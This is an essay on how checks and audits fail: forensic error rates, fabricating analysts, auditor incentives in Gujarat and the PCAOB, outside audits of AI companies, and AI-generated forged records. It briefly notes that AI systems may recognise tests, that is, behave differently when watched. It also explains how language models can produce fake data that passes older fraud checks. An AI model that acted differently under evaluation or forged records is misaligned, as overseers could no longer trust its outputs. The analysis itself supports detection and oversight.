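A 2014 study of fingerprint examiners by the Miami-Dade police found 42 false matches in 995 conclusive comparisons, a rate of 1 in 24 with an upper bound of 1 in 18. Thirty-five of the 42 appeared to be clerical errors, though the researchers could not be certain. Without them, the rate drops to 1 in 137 and the bound to 1 in 73. PCAST counted them, sensibly, because researchers who discard errors after seeing the results can make any method look good. A clerical error could also convict an innocent person. But a juror who heard only "1 in 18" would probably think examiners misjudge prints far more often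 than the study suggests.

The Justice Department argued that verification makes false matches much rarer. If two examiners each make one false match in 604 comparisons, and their errors are independent, both will wrongly match the same pair only once in 364,816 comparisons (604²). PCAST objected that examiners may fail on the same difficult pairs, so nobody can multiply the rates without first testing whether the errors are independent. In the Miami-Dade study, second examiners checked 15 of the false matches and repeated none of them. That is mildly encouraging, but several FBI examiners had agreed on the false match to Mayfield.

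### Is "inconclusive" a wrong answer?

The newest large study shows how much an error rate depends on how examiners who decline to decide are counted. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) tested 156 examiners in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*. Each examiner was assigned 20 pairs of prints from the same finger and 80 from different fingers, without knowing the proportions (To and Cuellar, 2026, *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*). "No value" in the table means that the examiner thought the latent print was too poor to use.

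| Examiner's answer | Same finger | Different fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% (false match) |
| Exclusion | 4.2% (false exclusion) | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| No value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

The examiners' answers on prints from different fingers give three different error rates, depending on how the answers are counted. False matches make up 0.2% of all the answers. If we count only identifications and exclusions, they make up about 0.29% (0.2 / (0.2 + 69.8)). If we count inconclusive answers as errors along with false matches, 13.1% of all the answers were wrong.

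According to *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022), researchers almost always score inconclusive answers as correct. This can be reasonable, because a smudged print may not contain enough detail for anyone to decide. But an examiner who calls every difficult pair inconclusive will have a perfect record in the study, and may still make decisions about equally difficult prints in real cases. *The Neglected Error* (2024) reports that researchers have not agreed on how to score these answers, and cites the psychologist Nicholas Scurich's objection that an inconclusive answer is not "a pass".

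The choice affects many answers. *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies* (2019) counts 4,907 inconclusive answers among the 17,121 responses in the 2011 study, or about 29%. Reporting the full table, as Hicklin and colleagues did, is better than choosing one rate because readers can then calculate the rate that suits their question.

### Hair that looked alike

Hair examiners compare hairs under a microscope. In 2012 the Justice Department and the FBI began reviewing examiners' testimony in more than 3,000 criminal cases. The first results, released in 2015, covered trials in which an FBI examiner's testimony had counted against the defendant. In more than 95% of those trials, the examiner had made scientifically invalid statements.

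The review assessed what examiners told juries, for example whether they overstated how strongly a similar hair pointed to the defendant, so the 95% is not the share of hair matches that were false. A 2002 FBI study gives a better idea of accuracy. It used DNA to retest 80 pairs of hairs that examiners had found indistinguishable, and nine pairs, or 11%, came from different people. The examiners' notes on those nine pairs could have been entirely correct, because the hairs may have looked the same. The 11% is not directly comparable to the fingerprint rates, because it is the share of declared matches that were wrong, which depends on how often the police had the right suspect.

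### The objections, and PCAST's reply

Prosecutors and forensic scientists mostly rejected PCAST's conclusions. Koehler reports that the National District Attorneys Association called the report "scientifically irresponsible" and accused PCAST of ignoring a large body of research. The association also argued that these methods partly involve technical or specialised knowledge, and so do not have to meet the legal standard for scientific evidence. The FBI said PCAST had invented its own criteria and overlooked many published studies that met them. Attorney General Loretta Lynch announced that the Justice Department would not adopt the recommendations on what evidence courts should admit, according to Physics Today's *Courtroom forensic evidence often lacks scientific validity, report finds* (2016).

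It was easy to check whether PCAST had missed studies. In an addendum, PCAST (2017) describes asking for any research it had missed and examining more than 400 papers that 26 respondents cited. It had already reviewed the vast majority of them, and none established the validity of bite-mark analysis. The Justice Department told PCAST in late December 2016 that it had no further studies to offer.

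Some examiners compared themselves to doctors, who often rely on experience with untested treatments. PCAST replied that doctors act with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, while the law requires an expert witness to use reliable methods. A committee of hair and fibre specialists admitted that nobody knew the error rate of hair comparison, but denied that this made the field less scientific. This was the weakest objection, because a jury can't tell how much a match is worth without knowing how often different people's hairs look alike.

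Fingerprint specialists made the better point that if only black-box studies counted, laboratories might spend their limited research money on those studies and neglect work on why examiners make mistakes. PCAST agreed that for fingerprints, where black-box studies had already measured accuracy, developing objective methods would now be more valuable than running many more of them.

The evidence on fingerprint examination has grown slowly since then. In *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025) count only one new black-box study, by Hicklin and colleagues, comparable to those PCAST relied on. They accept that examiners can be very accurate, but argue that this doesn't validate the ACE-V method, because examiners apply it in different ways and the studies don't show which way works. This objection is serious for a laboratory that wants to train new examiners,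 though measured accuracy still matters more to a jury deciding how far to trust examiners in general.

An average error rate is also a poor guide to one examiner's accuracy. In the 2025 study, a single examiner made most of the false matches. The average doesn't measure how often examiners err on prints as poor as the one in a particular trial, either. Discredited techniques, including bite-mark analysis, also still appear in American courtrooms, Criminal Legal News reported in December 2025.

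### Analysts who invented results

Drug chemistry and DNA analysis have a far stronger scientific basis than bite-mark analysis, but a sound method doesn't help if the analyst doesn't use it. Annie Dookhan, a chemist at a Massachusetts state laboratory in Boston, reported drugs in samples that she had only looked at. Because looking took much less time than testing, she reported several times as many results as her colleagues. She pleaded guilty in 2013, and in 2017 the state's highest court dismissed more than 21,000 drug cases.

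As a second check, another chemist at the laboratory ran samples through a machine. According to prosecutors, when the machine's result contradicted Dookhan's, she sometimes altered the sample so that a retest would match her result. Even if the second chemist and the machine made no errors, they could confirm a false result because Dookhan could alter the samples they tested.

Yvonne Woods worked for 29 years as a DNA scientist at the Colorado Bureau of Investigation, whose laboratory was accredited. In 2023 the bureau discovered that data were missing from one of her old cases. It then found problems in more than 1,000 cases, where she had deleted or altered data and skipped required steps. The bureau did not find that she had invented DNA matches. Colleagues had raised concerns years earlier, and the bureau took her off casework in 2018 but later let her return. Prosecutors charged her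 with 102 felonies in January 2025.

Reviewers had approved Woods's cases based on files she had already edited, so they were in the same position as the auditors of McKesson & Robbins.

### Rituals of verification

In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), Michael Power described how auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Auditors usually can't judge a surgeon's operations or a lecturer's teaching, so they check whether the hospital or university has a system for controlling its own quality. The organisation learns to produce the records auditors want, and the public takes comfort from a certificate that may be poor evidence of how good the surgery or teaching is. Power thought auditing had expanded without good evidence of what it achieved.

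His argument fits fingerprints and bite marks well. Both fields had professional societies, certificates and written standards, but PCAST points out that pseudosciences have them too. When researchers tested the two methods, they found that fingerprint examiners were fairly accurate and bite-mark examiners were not, a difference nobody could have predicted from the paperwork.

Power's argument explains Dookhan's case less well. A second test on a machine was a real check of the result, and it failed because she could tamper with the sample. The Colorado case counts somewhat in favour of documentation, since missing data exposed Woods. But the accredited laboratory had kept the records for years before anyone acted on the gaps in them.

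### Test cases that examiners can't recognise

Accredited laboratories have to give their examiners proficiency tests. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares these to calibration checks on an instrument, which can show that it is faulty but can't guarantee accurate measurements in the field. The tests are often easy, and the president of the leading American supplier has said publicly that "Easy tests are favored by the community." *Blind testing in firearms* explains that examiners also know when they are being tested, because the packaging and paperwork differ from those of ordinary cases. People who know they are being tested may take more care, and developers who give AI systems questions with known answers have to allow for the possibility that the systems do too.

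In a blind proficiency test, a laboratory slips an invented case into an examiner's ordinary work, much as the US Transportation Security Administration sends weapons through airport checkpoints in luggage. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center does this in six sections, including drugs, firearms, fingerprints and DNA. Staff studied how the police submit evidence to each section so that the invented cases would look real. The laboratory's quality staff create and submit the samples. The programme tests the whole laboratory, from the arrival of the evidence to the final report.

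Testing the whole process can reveal failures that a black-box study, which gives examiners ready-made pairs of prints, would miss. CSAFE (2025), from a federally funded forensic research centre, reports on examiners who searched a fingerprint database for matches to test prints. The examiners made no false matches. When the search returned the right person, they overlooked that person only twice. But they concluded that 41% of the test prints had no match, although the right person was in the database every time. In nearly all these cases, the search had failed to return the right person.

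A blind test would also have been a good way to catch Dookhan. If someone had submitted a harmless white powder as suspected cocaine and she had reported it as cocaine without testing it, that one sample would have been enough to start an investigation. To check Woods, the laboratory could have submitted a sample with a known trace of DNA and compared her report with what it had put in.

Blind tests can expose invented results and serious incompetence fairly quickly, but rare errors by honest examiners are much harder to measure this way. A laboratory would need 916 blind comparisons of prints from different fingers, with no false match, to be 95% confident that its false-match rate was below 1 in 306, according to the formula auditors use for samples without errors. No single examiner is likely to complete that many, so laboratories still need large studies to estimate how often a method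 fails.

In 2016 PCAST hoped that large laboratories would widely use blind tests within five years. Gardner and Neuman (2023) report in *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners* that adoption has been slow, although laboratory managers have become more interested. A convincing fake case takes work to prepare, and someone outside the examiner's section has to know the right answer and keep it secret.

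## Who chooses, pays and inspects the checker

A blind test works only if the people who set it want to know the result, and many checkers are better off not knowing. Suppose a textile factory pays an auditor 24,000 rupees (about $480) for a report on its smoke and waste water. Visiting the factory, taking samples and having a laboratory analyse them costs about 40,000 rupees. The auditor would lose about 16,000 rupees by doing the work, and might also lose the client if the results were bad. Inventing acceptable numbers lets the auditor keep both the fee and the client. Anyone with the right equipment could measure the pollution again, but neither the factory nor the auditor has a reason to want that.

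### Auditors assigned at random in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether different incentives would make auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat report more honestly. Since 1996, factories likely to pollute heavily had needed a yearly audit, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The system had safeguards on paper: auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report.

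To test the honesty of the usual reports, the researchers had engineering colleges make unannounced visits and repeat the auditors' measurements. The legal limit for particles in chimney smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors working under the usual rules reported that 93% of factories were within the limit and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of it. The colleges found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

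The experiment covered 473 factories and changed the rules for about half of them. Each of these factories had to accept an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. The colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the fund paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

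Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution where the new ones applied, so the change was not due to better auditors. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still reported particle readings in the band just below the limit for 39% of factories, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

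The factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. A few very dirty factories under the old rules account for part of that difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because moderately dirty factories had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit.

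Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The changes probably depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still get work, even with a flat fee. If nobody repeated the measurements, an auditor could collect the higher fee and invent the numbers as before. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence that the bonus helped, but something else might have changed at the same time. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors if it had run longer.

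### Liability and verifiability in the laboratory

A society can hold experts responsible for bad work instead of changing who pays the checker. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) compared this with making it easier for customers to check what they had bought. A credence good is a product or service, such as a car repair, where the seller knows what the customer needs and the customer doesn't.

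The researchers had 936 students trade as sellers and customers. In car-repair terms, each customer had an even chance of needing a minor repair, which cost the seller 2 points, or a major one, which cost 6. A repair was worth 10 points to the customer if it solved the problem and nothing otherwise. The seller posted a price for each repair. If the customer agreed to trade, the seller learned which repair the customer needed, then decided which one to do and which price to charge.

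In this experiment, "verifiability" meant that the customer could see which repair the seller had done, so the seller couldn't do the minor one and charge for the major one. The customer still couldn't see which repair the car had needed. "Liability" meant that the rules of the game prevented the seller from doing a repair too small to solve the problem.

| | Neither | Verifiability only | Liability only | Both |
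|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who chose to trade | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Major problems that got only a minor repair | 53% | 60% | impossible | impossible |
| Share of the possible gains from trade achieved | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |

Economic theory had predicted that verifiability would work as well as liability. A seller could charge 6 for the minor repair and 10 for the major one, earning 4 points either way. Customers would see that the seller had no reason to do the wrong repair, and would trade. But sellers set prices with equal profits in only about 4% of cases. The prices they chose most often were 6 and 8, which earned them 4 points for a minor repair and 2 for a major one. A seller with those prices earned more by doing a minor repair even when the customer needed a major one.

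The software in the experiment made inadequate repairs impossible, so no customer had to prove anything or sue anyone. The experiment therefore doesn't show that punishing bad work matters more than being able to check it. Dulleck and colleagues point out that real liability requires someone to verify the outcome, which can be very hard. For example, a court can't easily measure whether a patient is still in pain.

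Verifiability in the experiment resembled an accurate log or an itemised bill. It protected customers from paying for work the seller hadn't done, but not from a seller who profited by doing the wrong work. Even with neither liability nor verifiability, 27% of sellers did the right repair in all 16 rounds.

Dulleck and colleagues also let customers choose among several sellers in some versions of the experiment. Competition lowered prices and increased trade but had no clear effect on how often sellers did too little. Price competition among checkers may likewise lower their fees without making them more thorough.

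### Two ways of checking a structure

On March 15, 2018, a new footbridge at Florida International University collapsed onto a busy road near Miami, killing six people. The designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had miscalculated both the load on one joint and the joint's strength. According to Construction Dive, the load was almost double FIGG's figure. Florida's transport department required an independent firm to review the whole design, and FIGG hired Louis Berger for the review. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, named FIGG's errors as the probable cause and Louis Berger's inadequate review as a contributing one.

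In a statement reprinted in ENR's *NTSB Vice Chairman Slams Design-Construction Team for Miami Bridge Collapse* (2019), NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg wrote that Louis Berger had cut its bid for that review by 43% to get the job and had also reduced what it would check. Equipment World's *NTSB* reports that the firm did not analyse the bridge at each stage of construction, saying this would have exceeded the budget and taken longer. The firm also lacked the required experience, and the transport department had not approved it for such reviews or noticed that it needed approval.

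Landsberg called the excuse about money "disingenuous and unconscionable", which is fair because the firm had accepted the job. But a competitor that quoted the real price of a full review might well have lost the contract, and the next designer would still have had to choose between a thorough reviewer and a cheap one.

Germany has a way of checking structures that avoids much of this. Under Gesetze Bayern's *§ 2 Prüfingenieure und Prüfsachverständige*, checking engineers (*Prüfingenieure*) in Bavaria work for the building authority, and a state ministry supervises them. A circular from that ministry, the Bayerisches Staatsministerium für Wohnen, Bau und Verkehr (2025), leaves the choice of engineer to the authority alone. The authority must spread the work evenly among the engineers in the region and disregard the builder's wishes.

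In Bavaria, an official schedule sets the checking engineer's fee. Under Gesetze Bayern's *§ 31 Höhe der Vergütung*, the engineer receives a basic fee for checking the calculations and another half of that fee for checking the construction drawings. The engineer also receives a supplement for checking a steel fabricator's workshop drawings, the kind of drawings in which the fatal change at the Hyatt Regency was introduced. The engineer therefore has little to gain by offering to check less for less money.

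The model rules of the Bauministerkonferenz, the conference of Germany's state building ministers, provide for two kinds of checker. One works for the authority. The owner hires the other, the *Prüfsachverständige*, who must by law be independent and need not follow the owner's instructions. In Bavaria, an owner who hires a structural checker of this second kind must pay according to the official fee schedule, so the owner still chooses the checker, but checkers don't compete on price.

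Hennecke (2021) explains in *Vier-Augen-Prinzip erhöht die Sicherheit am Bau* that the checkers are private engineers who also design structures, so they know current practice. They therefore also check the work of competitors and acquaintances. Hennecke says that foreign officials now come to Germany to study the system, but he was writing for Bavaria's chamber of engineers, whose members have an interest in it. The Bavarian rules resemble Gujarat's new ones in who chooses the checker and how much the checker earns. Comparing them with one collapse in Florida can't show how many design errors either system misses. Measuring that would require rechecking a random sample of approved designs, as the colleges did with the auditors' readings.

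### Inspecting the auditors

American companies still choose and pay their own auditors. When Congress reformed auditing in 2002, three former chairmen of the SEC supported forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. It did set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose inspectors re-examine a selection of each large audit firm's work every year. These inspections resemble the repeat measurements in Gujarat, but the United States does not assign auditors randomly or pay them from a central fund.

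The usual measure of an audit firm's performance is the share of its inspected audits in which it signed its opinion without enough evidence. Such a deficiency doesn't mean the audited company's accounts were wrong. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the rates for the six largest firms.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
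| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| **These four together** | **26%** | **20%** | **8%** |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Real improvement could explain much of the drop. The rates were already falling, and EY attributes its 2025 result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. A rate as low as 5% has also occurred before, as Deloitte's was 4% in 2020. Ho and Flook add that preliminary findings had pointed to an improvement in 2025, before the PCAOB's new chair took office in February 2026. That counts somewhat against the idea that the new board produced the whole drop by deleting its inspectors' findings.

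George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the legal office of the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, suspects that the agency has softened. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that the trend since 2022 would have given the four largest firms a deficiency rate of 17% in 2025, or 14% without the 2022 figures. Improvement usually slows as a rate approaches zero, but here it accelerated. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. The PCAOB had published a study explaining the firms' progress the year before, but it published none with the much better 2025 results.

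Kramer also found the dates on the reports odd. All four had carried the same date the year before, but this time the PCAOB dated Deloitte's and KPMG's May 21, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22. Firms can challenge draft findings before the board and then ask the SEC to review them, so the later dates might reflect successful challenges. EY had the largest fall in its rate, and the PCAOB's chair, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work there. Kramer admits to "piling one speculation on top of another", and a successful challenge might also have corrected a mistake by the inspectors.

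The fall in the four firms' deficiency rates is unlikely to be due to chance. The rates imply about 50 deficient audits out of 255 in 2024 and 20 out of 256 in 2025, and Kramer puts the odds of so large a drop by luck at 1 in 14,000. But inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, so the rate could also fall if inspectors changed their view of what is risky. The lower rates at BDO and Grant Thornton could likewise come from better auditing or softer inspection.

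The draft reports would be the most direct evidence. If the board removed many findings from the drafts, its reasons would show whether it was correcting errors or favouring the firms. The law keeps the drafts confidential, but as CLS Blue Sky Blog explains, a firm may show the findings about it to its clients' audit committees, and Congress could probably demand them. Even if the drafts match the final reports, the inspectors themselves might have become more lenient.

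To test that, the PCAOB could give outside inspectors a mix of audit files from 2024 and 2025 with the dates and earlier findings removed. If the outsiders also found far fewer deficiencies in the 2025 files, the audits had probably improved. The files should come from audits the PCAOB picked at random, so that a change in its view of risk couldn't affect the result. Companies' later corrections to their accounts would be another test, but they can take years to appear.

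### Outside auditors for AI companies

AI companies are starting to let in outside checkers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for independent auditors who can examine the leading companies' confidential records, models and decisions. They define four levels of assurance and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth.

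Several of the paper's recommendations fit the evidence from Gujarat. It recommends standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a body like the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It is less definite about money, and calls for urgent work on ways to make auditors less financially dependent on the companies they audit. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models. These organisations would gain work from the proposals, though stricter rules on independence would also restrict them.

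In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

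*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) warns that a company can distort even a hired consultant's work if it controls publication, and cites an audit of the hiring-software company HireVue. A report that Anthropic can't veto is much better protected. But Anthropic and OpenAI both selected their own evaluators, as factories in Gujarat did under the old rules. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners answer to a government agency that the bank did not choose.

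The White House has set deadlines for broader outside audits of AI companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. The commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the hiring deadline, so the first contracts may not specify what the auditors should test. If each company hires its own auditor, auditors known for leniency will be in demand.

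With only six companies, the Gujarat rules would be fairly simple to try. The companies could pay into a common fund, and a public body could choose each company's auditor at random from a list of qualified auditors. The fund would also pay a second auditor to repeat a random sample of the tests without seeing the first auditor's results. Yearly draws might be too frequent, because an auditor needs time to learn how a company trains and protects its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

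## When forging a record costs less than doing the work

An auditor in Gujarat who invented a factory's pollution readings avoided about 40,000 rupees' worth of sampling and laboratory work, and writing the numbers down took only minutes. People who rely on notebooks, workpapers and patient files usually assume that a convincing false record takes almost as much effort as honest work, or that the fear of getting caught keeps experts honest.

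The forging cost of a record is what it costs to produce one that passes inspection without doing the work it describes. Forging pays when

*h* − *f* > *p* × *F*,

where *h* is the cost of honest work, *f* the forging cost, *p* the chance of detection and *F* the penalty. The left side is what the forger saves, and the right side is the average penalty the forger can expect.

Suppose a laboratory is hired to test the water in 50 wells, and doing the work honestly costs $10,000. Faking it convincingly would cost $8,000, because somebody would have to make up sampling sheets, instrument printouts and photographs that are all consistent. If the chance of being caught is 5% and the penalty is $50,000, the laboratory would save $2,000 by cheating but lose an average of $2,500 in penalties. If AI can produce the same paperwork for $100, the saving rises to $9,900, and cheating leaves the laboratory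 $7,400 better off on average.

The table gives the chance of detection or the penalty at which forging would stop paying.

| Forging cost | Saving | Detection needed with a $50,000 penalty | Penalty needed with 5% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | $2,000 | 4% | $40,000 |
| $5,000 | $5,000 | 10% | $100,000 |
| $1,000 | $9,000 | 18% | $180,000 |
| $100 | $9,900 | 19.8% | $198,000 |
| $0 | $10,000 | 20% | $200,000 |

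Forging can't save more than the honest work costs, so even free forgery raises the necessary penalty only fivefold here. In general, if forging used to cost a share *s* of the honest work and becomes free, the expected penalty has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). That factor is 5 if *s* was 80%, but only 1.25 if it was 20%. Cheap forgery by AI therefore raises the necessary penalty most where forging used to cost nearly as much as the honest work.

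A fivefold increase may still be impossible. A laboratory worth $60,000 can't pay a $200,000 fine, and if ten of 10,000 invoices are forged, an auditor who samples 59 has only about a 6% chance of finding at least one forgery.

The inequality covers only experts who cheat to save work. The conspirators at McKesson & Robbins forged documents to support $19 million of nonexistent assets, and their fraud could have been profitable even if the forgeries had cost more than honest trading. The inequality also leaves out motives other than money. Under Gujarat's new rules, the gap in pay between the most and least accurate auditors was smaller than the cost of an honest audit, but false reports still fell sharply. The auditors may have worried about future work, and some were probably glad to stop lying.

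### Paying to check and paying to falsify

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied an investor who can see a firm's profits only through a paid audit. If the two sides must agree in advance exactly which circumstances will trigger an audit, their best contract resembles an ordinary loan. Suppose the firm owes $100,000. If it pays in full, nobody audits it. If it says it can't, an auditor examines the books for $5,000, and the firm pays a smaller sum that depends on what the auditor finds. A firm that earned $150,000 gains nothing by claiming it can't pay, because the auditor would find the money.

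The investor therefore pays for checks only when the firm makes a claim that would reduce its payment to the investor. Townsend also showed that random audits can make one side better off than a fixed rule about when to audit would, without making the other worse off. But the model assumes that an audit always reveals the true profit, and that assumption fails if the auditor sees only documents the firm could have forged.

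Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification*, modeled contracts where everyone can see the result for free, but one side can falsify it at a cost. For many kinds of falsification cost, the best contract that gives nobody a reason to falsify has a fixed payment for low results. For higher results, the payment rises by less than a dollar for each extra dollar of the result.

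Suppose a shop's rent depends on the sales the tenant reports, and hiding a dollar of sales takes effort worth 30 cents to the tenant. The tenant gains 10 cents by hiding a dollar if the landlord takes 40 cents of it, but loses 5 cents if the landlord takes 25. As hiding sales gets easier, the share the landlord can safely ask for shrinks, and once hiding takes no effort, only a fixed rent will work. By the same logic, an overseer who can neither detect forged records nor make forgery harder should stop basing rewards on the records.

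### BF Borgers: last year's papers with new dates

Forging records already took little effort in some professions before AI. According to *SEC Charges Auditor BF Borgers with "Massive Fraud"* (SEC, 2024), staff at the American audit firm copied the workpapers from a client's previous audit, changed the dates, and passed them off as current. The papers described planning meetings and reviews that never happened. The SEC also reports that one employee applied the sign-offs in the names of the partner, the quality reviewer and a staff auditor, all within seconds of one another.

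BF Borgers' deficient audits and reviews went into more than 1,500 SEC filings between January 2021 and June 2023. The firm and its owner settled without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to pay a combined $14 million, or less than $9,400 per filing. If skipping the work saved more than that per filing, skipping it would still have been profitable after the fines. But the SEC also permanently barred both from practising before it as accountants, which probably cost them far more.

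Accounting Today's *SEC shuts down auditor BF Borgers* reports that the PCAOB reviewed 11 of the firm's audits in 2022 and found significant deficiencies in all of them. But a deficient audit isn't necessarily a forged one, and the SEC did not bring charges until May 2024. The firm had grown quickly, and in 2021 it dominated the rankings for new SEC audit clients.

AI could have made this fraud harder to detect, though it could hardly have saved much work. An inspector who compares two years' workpapers can see that only the dates differ. A language model could have written new minutes for each imaginary meeting, with different risks for each client, and a simple program could have spaced out the sign-offs.

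### Ten averages or thousands of cells

An overseer can make a record harder to forge by asking for more detail. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) describes what happened when a medical journal did this. Carlisle, an editor at *Anaesthesia*, examined all 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them, the researchers supplied a spreadsheet of every patient's measurements.

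Carlisle found false data in 67 of those 153 trials (44%), but in 6 of the 373 without a spreadsheet (2%). He labelled 40 of the 153 "zombies", meaning he judged them so flawed that a journal would have retracted them if the problems had been discovered after publication, compared with 3 of the 373.

A typical paper summarises each group of patients with an average and a measure of spread for about five characteristics, such as age and weight. Those ten or so numbers are easy to invent. The median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells, and inventing that many by hand without leaving a pattern is much harder. Some researchers had copied blocks of rows or reused a sequence of values further down a column. When Carlisle tested whether the groups' published averages were suspiciously alike or different, about 84% of the trials with false data passed.

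The gap between 44% and 2% exaggerates the effect of asking for spreadsheets, because at first the journal asked only when a trial already looked suspicious. From early 2019 it routinely requested them from the countries that submitted the most papers, including China, India, Egypt and Japan. Comparing all the trials before and after that change largely avoids the problem.

| Submitted | Trials | With a spreadsheet | False data found |
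|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 2019 | 314 | 16 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| After March 2019 | 212 | 137 (65%) | 61 (29%) |

Most of the increase probably came from access to the spreadsheets, since researchers are unlikely to have suddenly become seven times as dishonest. The exact rates are less certain. Carlisle made all the judgments himself, and he knew the authors and their countries. His definition of false data included wrong calculations, which can be honest mistakes. He also missed some false data. In one case he noticed repeated numbers only in the fourth revision of a paper, and its authors said a medical student had made up the data.

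Asking for the data can also improve a paper before anyone examines the data. In 2023 and 2024 the same journal asked for patient data from 68 trials and received it for 59. Bramley (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given you*, reports that the researchers behind six trials responded by pointing out errors in their own papers. Another group withdrew its paper without sending any data. Bramley suggests that authors check their work when they expect scrutiny, which fits the drop in missing money in the Indonesian villages that knew auditors were coming.

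### Records made by AI

Carlisle's method worked largely because inventing thousands of realistic numbers by hand is tedious, and people took shortcuts. A computer can generate the numbers without those shortcuts. Programmers could always write code to invent a dataset, but with AI a forger can do it without knowing how to program or much about the subject.

In *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o produce tables of surgical patient data from written instructions, without showing it any real records, and compared the results with a database of real operations. They wanted data that researchers could share without exposing anyone's medical history. They point out that language models reduce the expertise and computing power needed to make such data. This also makes it easier to forge patient records.

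AI-written notes can also look real to specialists. In *A study of generative large language model for medical research and healthcare* (2023), physicians could not tell clinical text written by a model called GatorTronGPT from text written by people. On a scale from 1 to 9, they gave the model's text 6.57 for readability and 7.0 for clinical relevance, compared with 6.93 and 6.97 for the human text. These scores measure how well the notes read, and a nurse who had treated the supposed patient could still have spotted an invented note.

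In physics, AI can calculate false measurements from textbook equations. *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI* (2026) points out that this works well partly because physicists often select data that fit simple models. Someone can start with a request as short as "generate data for a qubit", the basic unit of a quantum computer. Jan Hendrik Schön was caught after he published identical noise for different experiments, a mistake that any program with a random number generator can avoid.

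Older tests for false data catch fewer forgeries made with AI. One test, GRIM, checks whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. If 20 patients rate their pain in whole numbers, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so an average of 3.47 is impossible. A forger who makes up a plausible average may fail this test, but one who has AI invent 20 ratings and then calculates their average will pass. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026), which proposes a way to detect AI-invented tables, notes that the older tests were not designed for papers that a language model could write in full. Software for detecting AI-written text often does worse on unfamiliar subjects or after a person has edited the text.

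*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) argues more generally that a great many datasets share the same averages, correlations and other statistics, but only a tiny fraction could have come from real measurements of a physical system. A dataset with impossible statistics must therefore be wrong, but one with realistic statistics may still be invented. This also limits the central monitoring of clinical trials, which found the fraudulent hospital in the stroke study because its patients' blood pressure hardly varied.

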